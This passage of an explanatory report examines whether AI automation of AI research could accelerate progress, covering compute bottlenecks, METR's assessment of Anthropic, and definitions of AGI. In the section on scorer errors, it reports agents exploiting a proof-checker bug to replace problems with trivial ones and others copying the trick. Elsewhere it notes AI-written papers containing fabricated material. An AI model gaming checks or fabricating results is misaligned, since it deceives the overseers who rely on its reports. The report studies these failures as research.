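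Suppose ρ is −0.4 and computing power stays at 1. As labour grows, *L*^(−0.4) shrinks towards 0, because it is the same as 1/*L*^0.4. With unlimited labour only the first term remains:

*Y* = 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^(−2.5) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

So even an infinite number of researchers could make progress only 5.7 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ.

| ρ | 900 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
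|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

These figures leave out duplicated work, which would lower them. If ρ is −0.4, a company gets most of the benefit from its first few hundred agents per researcher, and almost nothing from the next million. The feedback loop between better software and more agents then stops, because extra agents no longer speed up research, which keeps getting harder.

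The ceiling is not permanent, since it rises in proportion to computing power. A company that doubled its chips would double it.

### Is AI research like a factory?

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a feedback loop based on software alone would fade before AI became ten times as efficient. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

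Davidson considers these numbers a poor guide to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Many of the studies also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers cannot use them well at first, but it can reorganise over time. Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0, and fast agents might reorganise a laboratory within weeks.

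Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if all their colleagues became as good as the best one. Their median guess was sixfold, already above the 5.7-fold ceiling.

Davidson adds that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A laboratory also needs only one good way around the shortage of computing power. It might learn from smaller experiments, design better ones or improve the software that surrounds existing models.

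Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, computing power would hardly limit the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. His range for ρ depends partly on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. He formed that view by talking to AI researchers, so his range is not independent of evidence like Forethought's interviews.

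The argument that experiments will need less compute may fail, because an experiment might teach researchers little unless it is nearly as large as the models they are about to train. More efficient software would not solve this, because developers also use it to make their largest models more capable, and the experiments have to keep up. Davidson replies that the number of such *near-frontier experiments* has fallen over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow down. This is fair evidence against a hard limit on progress, though the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and may have made up for the loss.

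### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship in AI companies. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how computing power per employee changed with the price of labour relative to that of computing power.

Their result is an *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means no ceiling, and a value below 1 means there is one. (The manufacturing value of −0.4 for ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.7.)

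Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and a second input to AI research. With computing power as the second input, the estimate was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power. With near-frontier experiments as the second input, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

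The two estimates disagree because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing throughout the period. If the input is computing power, that growing share went to something that had become much cheaper, as one would expect if computing power can replace labour. If the input is near-frontier experiments, their price rose faster than wages because the largest models were growing so quickly. Companies still spent a larger share on them, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

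Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the cost of computing in another way. They call the results qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling, though a very high one of more than 300 times the present pace.

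*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so experiments used nine times as much as training rather than a third as much. An error in this ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

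A company could get better evidence by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people to make this experiment cheaper. A still cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the returns to software research are uncertain for a similar reason: labour and computing power grew together in the past.

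### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with less labour than usual. They compare three companies that use the same total computing power, equal to 10 million NVIDIA H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
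| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | A normal mixture | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most about a tenth of its year. They argue that if losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining even more labour should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

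The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp differs in some ways from the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. For example, SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, to allow for a large workforce duplicating more work. The comparison also assumes that developers have found a way to make AI researchers think differently from each other.

Labour could still matter much more when it is scarce than when it is plentiful. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm, which would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. If we ignore ability and count one worker who is ten times as fast as ten workers, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. Under the CES formula with ρ at −0.4, SlowCorp makes 1/57 as much progress as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp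 makes only 5 times as much. With ρ at 0, the figures are 1/16 and 50 times. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make far less progress and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that this would require labour and computing power to be almost exactly in balance at today's companies, which would be a strange coincidence. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers have remained useful throughout. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens whose researchers are as slow as SlowCorp's. These aliens could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that faster researchers would make little difference.

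A commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that near-frontier experiments are the real limit, and that their number did not grow ten-million-fold. One reply was that AI researchers could deliberately aim for a smaller model, so that their chips could run many experiments close to its full size. This might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, equivalent to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms, but a large enough speed-up would make that worthwhile. The commenter found this plausible, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2.

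Another reader thought SlowCorp would instead fail because nobody has developed methods for doing research with its 625,000 chips per researcher. A fairer comparison would be a SlowCorp that had always worked this way and had automated much more of its experimentation. That company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but how much slower is very hard to guess. This considerably weakens the thought experiment, since the guess about SlowCorp is its only evidence.

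### Getting more from each experiment

Recent tests with AI agents give some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 5.0 do AI research under a rule meant to keep it from sitting idle between experiments: it had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The more tokens it used, the larger the efficiency gains it found. Under the rule, it often predicted an experiment's numerical result in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. Forethought's researchers had hoped for these improvements, but the test does not show where the gains would end.

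More computing power doesn't necessarily help an agent that plans its experiments badly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, faster chips for eight research projects, but the average score of Codex's papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The limit was the agent's ability to design experiments. This is weak evidence about the scenario, whose agents would be as good as human researchers. Once agents design experiments well, computing power could become the limit again.

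Agents may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose a model's computing costs come equally from two processes, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls by only 45%, and half of the original cost would remain even if that process became free. Some methods are already close to their limits. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when agents run out of improvements in the areas where they are most useful.

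### Chemistry, factories and patients

AI experiments run on computers and get cheaper as software improves, but researchers in most other sciences have to wait for physical processes. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take a certain time and that heavy objects can move only so fast. Living organisms and the weather are too complex for computers to simulate precisely over long periods. An AI system might think of a new biological mechanism within minutes, but somebody would still have to test it in a laboratory.

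Human trials are among the slowest tests. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but it still had to test the drug on patients. Even if a million agents had discovered it in an afternoon, doctors would have had to give it to volunteers and wait to see whether it was safe and worked.

More agents could still increase the number of new drugs. If better selection raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Agents could also prepare many more candidates at once, though each trial needs its own patients and doctors. So medicine might advance much faster even though each drug would still take years to test.

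Manufacturing also affects AI research, since new chips would allow faster software progress only after factories had made them.

A Forethought researcher suggested that a company with abundant AI labour should use it to get faster feedback from the physical world, for example by designing laboratories very different from those built for human staff. That could shorten many delays, but the company would first have to build the laboratories, and it still could not make a slow disease progress faster.

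### When many agents search for errors in the scorer

Researchers also need to know whether their results are good. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a program picked the best solution, so adding agents that worked alone could never lower the final score. But if the program makes mistakes, a higher score doesn't always mean a better result.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of solving it and a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting on an error in the scorer that gives a wrong answer full marks. If each agent makes one attempt, a hundred agents have only a 1% chance of finding the error. A hundred thousand agents will find it about ten times on average but have only about a 10% chance of solving the problem, so most of the answers with full marks will be wrong.

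When agents communicate, only one of them needs to find the error. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. When the agents got stuck, one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on other unsolved problems.

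Some agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had assigned them to police it. They pointed it out to the others, tried to alert the conference organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that agents policing others would themselves have to resist collusion and persuasion by other agents.

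This case is encouraging because the same kind of system that exploited the error also exposed it. But it is only one simulation, and the objectors failed to stop the cheating. Their case was also easy to prove, since anyone could see the difference by comparing the original problem with the altered one. An error in the design of a long experiment would be harder to spot.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to make evaluation keep up with large groups of agents. AI systems could create new tests, for example by competing to set problems that others cannot solve. Or developers could judge agents by their progress on open-ended goals, such as scientific discovery. Such progress is harder to fake, but the feedback is slow and infrequent.

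AI reviewers could check more work, but they can be too generous. Both automatic reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did, and the papers contained a substantial amount of fabricated material. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would help little, because copies tend to make the same errors. As long as important results need a human check, the number of people who can check them limits how many a laboratory can rely on, however many agents it runs.

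## How much AI agents speed up research today

AI developers already use many agents in their own research, although these agents still fall short of human researchers at important parts of the job. If the scenario is right, some of the speed-up it predicts should already be visible. Reports of a speed-up can refer to three different quantities:

- Time saved on a task: how much sooner someone finishes one piece of work with AI.
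- Output per researcher: how much more useful work a person gets done, counting every part of the job.
- Pace of progress: how much faster a company or a field advances.

Agents can greatly speed up one research task while speeding up overall progress only a little. Suppose a researcher spends five days writing the code for an experiment and another five deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days instead of 10, so the researcher's output rises 1.8-fold. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same and matters as much as labour, the pace of progress rises by the square root of 1.8, or about 1.35-fold.

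### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Some of the largest time savings come from software projects that many agents can divide among themselves. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. He wrote it in the programming language Zig, but memory errors kept causing crashes. In 2026 he had AI agents translate it into Rust, a language that catches many such errors before a program runs.

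According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 instances of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines of code. Sumner thought a human team would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long. Willison (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 at public prices. If all 64 instances ran continuously, each cost just under $10 an hour. The instances read more than 100 tokens for every token they wrote, which fits the earlier point that agents put a heavy load on memory.

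The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner planned the work, with detailed written instructions that only a Rust expert would fully understand. He had Claude translate 3 of the 1,448 files as a trial, then asked separate instances to criticise the result. He divided the remaining files so that agents could work independently, but they got in each other's way at first, and fixing this took about a day.

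In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The one-year comparison is his own estimate. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Translating a program suits a large group of agents because the old program defines what the new one has to do, and most files can be translated separately. Searching for security flaws has a similar structure. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Few research projects have such a clearly defined result. The benefit may also be smaller than the time saved suggests, if nobody would have spent a year on the job without AI.

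### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for output per researcher. In the simplest version, output is

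code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5 and assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between code and other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. With a lower value, extra code is less useful unless researchers also do more of the other work. Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on σ.

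| σ | How much faster researchers code | Share of time they now spend coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers spend less time coding and can use the time they save for other work. They must then be coding very fast to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

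The same reasoning limits how severe the bottleneck can be. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, researchers could at most double their output, including the amount of code they produce, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase in code rules out such a fixed requirement, unless much of the new code is of little value.

Some of the increase in code is probably just more lines for the same work. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. After correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, METR's Kwa estimates that output grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's overall estimate is a factor of about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree.

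Kwa converts output into pace using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

Surveys of people who use AI show a similar gap between speed and value. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of work was only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even these figures may be too high, because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. That result is weak evidence about today's much better agents. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, but many developers would not work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once could not reliably measure the time they spent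 on each task.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Productivity estimates measure the pace of progress only indirectly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

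Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

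The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The acceleration in AI progress is clear only when unreleased internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

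METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, other changes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast.

The agents behind this increase are less capable than those in the scenario. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, people working with agents below human level have already produced a substantial part of the predicted effect. But the assessment doesn't separate the effect of running many agents from that of having better ones.

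Outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the removals included most of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present acceleration are also missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

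*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The details behind this judgment are missing, so readers have to take it on trust. It is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR's figures cover tasks with clear answers, and scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

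### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause.

In April 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was well short of a lasting doubling. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be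 above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that the company already had. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

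The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But the filing therefore does not independently confirm METR's estimate. Anthropic has accepted that a doubling is happening or close, but has not publicly confirmed that its current models have caused one.

### How much labour it takes to double progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the effective amount of research labour by much more. Greenblatt's formula implies a factor of about 3.5. Cotra's calculation has two further steps, which raise the estimate to roughly 10.

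The first is that models improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in algorithms. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

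The second step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which means the labour gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for today to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Anthropic's earlier estimate was much higher. When its staff reported becoming about four times as productive, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times that gain, or roughly a 40-fold speed-up in labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this, and argues that such a speed-up would much more than double the pace of progress. The scenario's million extra agents would add less if Anthropic's estimate is right.

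Cotra's tenfold gain is in speed rather than the number of workers, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up as much by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### Agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve the model's scores on several safety tests without making it much less capable in general.

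The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to design methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

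This is good evidence that agents can do some research without expert guidance. The comparison with people is less informative, because the researchers had to produce their methods in one attempt and would probably have done better if they could have tested and revised their ideas. The experiment also doesn't measure how much agents would speed up alignment research as a whole.

Success was easy to measure on all ten failures, but it is hard to measure in much of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. People still have to judge this kind of research, and agents are not yet good at planning it. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful,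 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### If today's abilities became cheap

Even if the best models stopped improving, the work they can already do would probably keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect *Cognitive Industrialization*. They compare it to mechanical industrialization, which made standard goods cheap and let buyers easily switch between suppliers. Companies would likewise buy routine intellectual work as a commodity.

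Genewein and colleagues assume that costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, the $165,000 Bun translation would cost about $160 in five years. They cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition. But most of the assumed fall comes from better algorithms. If algorithms and the models' abilities both stopped improving, and only hardware kept getting cheaper, by 1.5-fold a year, the translation would still cost about $22,000 after five years.

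Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could pay a few dollars for AI work on the scale of this year's mathematical discoveries. They think some degree of industrialisation is highly plausible, even if their estimates are wrong by several factors of ten or the trends last only another five years. Industrialisation would matter less in areas that need the very best models, such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

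If agents' abilities stayed fixed, people would still have to do the same steps. If Sumner's planning and checking were worth $20,000, a translation like Bun's would always cost at least that much, however cheap the agents became. Genewein and colleagues expect such steps to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

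## What counts as one human-level general intelligence

Today's agents speed up research but cannot do a researcher's whole job. How far they are from human level, or whether they have reached it, depends partly on what "human-level" means.

The term AGI has never had a fixed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for machines that could do essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Several definitions are now in use, and they set very different thresholds.

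### Competing definitions

Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, has a similar definition, but its "competent AGI" has to match the median *skilled* person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* The median adult cannot translate a Japanese contract, so even a poor translation beats theirs, but the median translator is much harder to match. Morris and colleagues rated language models one level lower, as "emerging AGI", and Todd reports that they kept this rating in a 2025 update.

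*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. The paper's tests measure these abilities directly rather than whether the AI can do any particular job.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, uses AGI as shorthand for a system that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) notes that such a system might exist well before employers widely adopted it. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, concluded that as of September 2025 AI systems lacked the abilities needed to automate most cognitive labour.

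Other definitions concern AI research alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can fully automate AI research and development, replacing even the best people who do it. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar category, "Recursive AI", which they keep separate from AGI and say could arrive before or after it.

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

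intelligence of π = the sum over all μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is any environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments count most, but the sum includes every computable one. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The scale has no mark for human level. Its theoretical maximum is what Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI, which they treat as the endpoint of a continuum that includes AGI and ASI.

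### How the Hendrycks score works

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is the closest of these to a measurement. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and divides intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten abilities, adapted human tests to measure them, and gave each a weight of 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
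|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
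| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 lost 22 of its 43 missing points on the three kinds of memory. Long-term storage was the worst, and both models scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system that cannot keep learning has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers partly work around the problem by giving models very long texts or letting them search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can hide the weakness.

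These scores are for outdated models. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher when running as an agent, especially on memory, but very much doubted it would reach 100%.

The score also cannot measure progress beyond its maximum. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the theorems that AI systems have proved since then would not have added any points.

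*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that tests made for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites some evidence for this doubt, an experiment in which Jung and colleagues ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those tests measured attitudes, not abilities, so the result casts doubt on the method but does not refute the 57%.

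### Can nine strengths make up for one gap?

Adding up ten equally weighted scores implies that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

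In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the scores with averages that penalise weak abilities more heavily. GPT-5 scored 58% by the ordinary average in Fourati's data, one point above the total in the table. The *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gave 16%. The even stricter *harmonic mean* gave 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over the whole range of means from ordinary to harmonic, gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

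The low figures depend partly on how zeros are handled. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. For the system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth, replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 25%, while replacing it with 1% gives 63%. No test can distinguish memory at 1% of full marks from memory at one millionth, so nobody can say which replacement is right.

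Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

Fourati's method is more useful for showing how much one improvement could matter. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Which average is better depends on the work. A system that can't store new memories can finish a short proof, but it would struggle to run a laboratory for a year.

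Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties and do not average across them. The list includes some that Hendrycks and colleagues do not score separately, such as attention, social cognition and *metacognition* (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They think a system that lags behind people in any one faculty clearly lacks human generality.

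Most people would fail this standard too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true share is higher, but someone who is typical overall will still be below the median in several. Burnell and colleagues give only hypothetical profiles, and say good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

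### A system that proves theorems but fails at freelance jobs

In 2026 AI proved that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or become infinite, within a finite time. These equations describe how a fluid flows when an outside force acts on it. Genewein and colleagues list this proof among several mathematical results that AI produced that year. A system could do such work and still fail more than half of a varied set of freelance jobs that paid professionals have completed, such as editing a video or drawing a floor plan.

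| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median human on most cognitive tasks | Probably | Most people could not do the freelance jobs either |
| Median skilled person on a wide range of tasks | No | The comparison is with people who do such jobs for a living |
| Well-educated adult's abilities | Unclear | The theorems add nothing to full marks in mathematics, and the jobs are not part of the test |
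| Able to automate most cognitive labour | No | It fails most of a sample of such labour |
| Able to replace the best AI researchers | Unclear | Video editing is irrelevant, but proving a given theorem is only part of research |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | No verdict | The measure gives a score without a threshold |

All the verdicts are based on the same facts about the system. The first two rows differ most sharply, because of the word "skilled". People may therefore agree completely about what current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

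### The argument that AGI already exists

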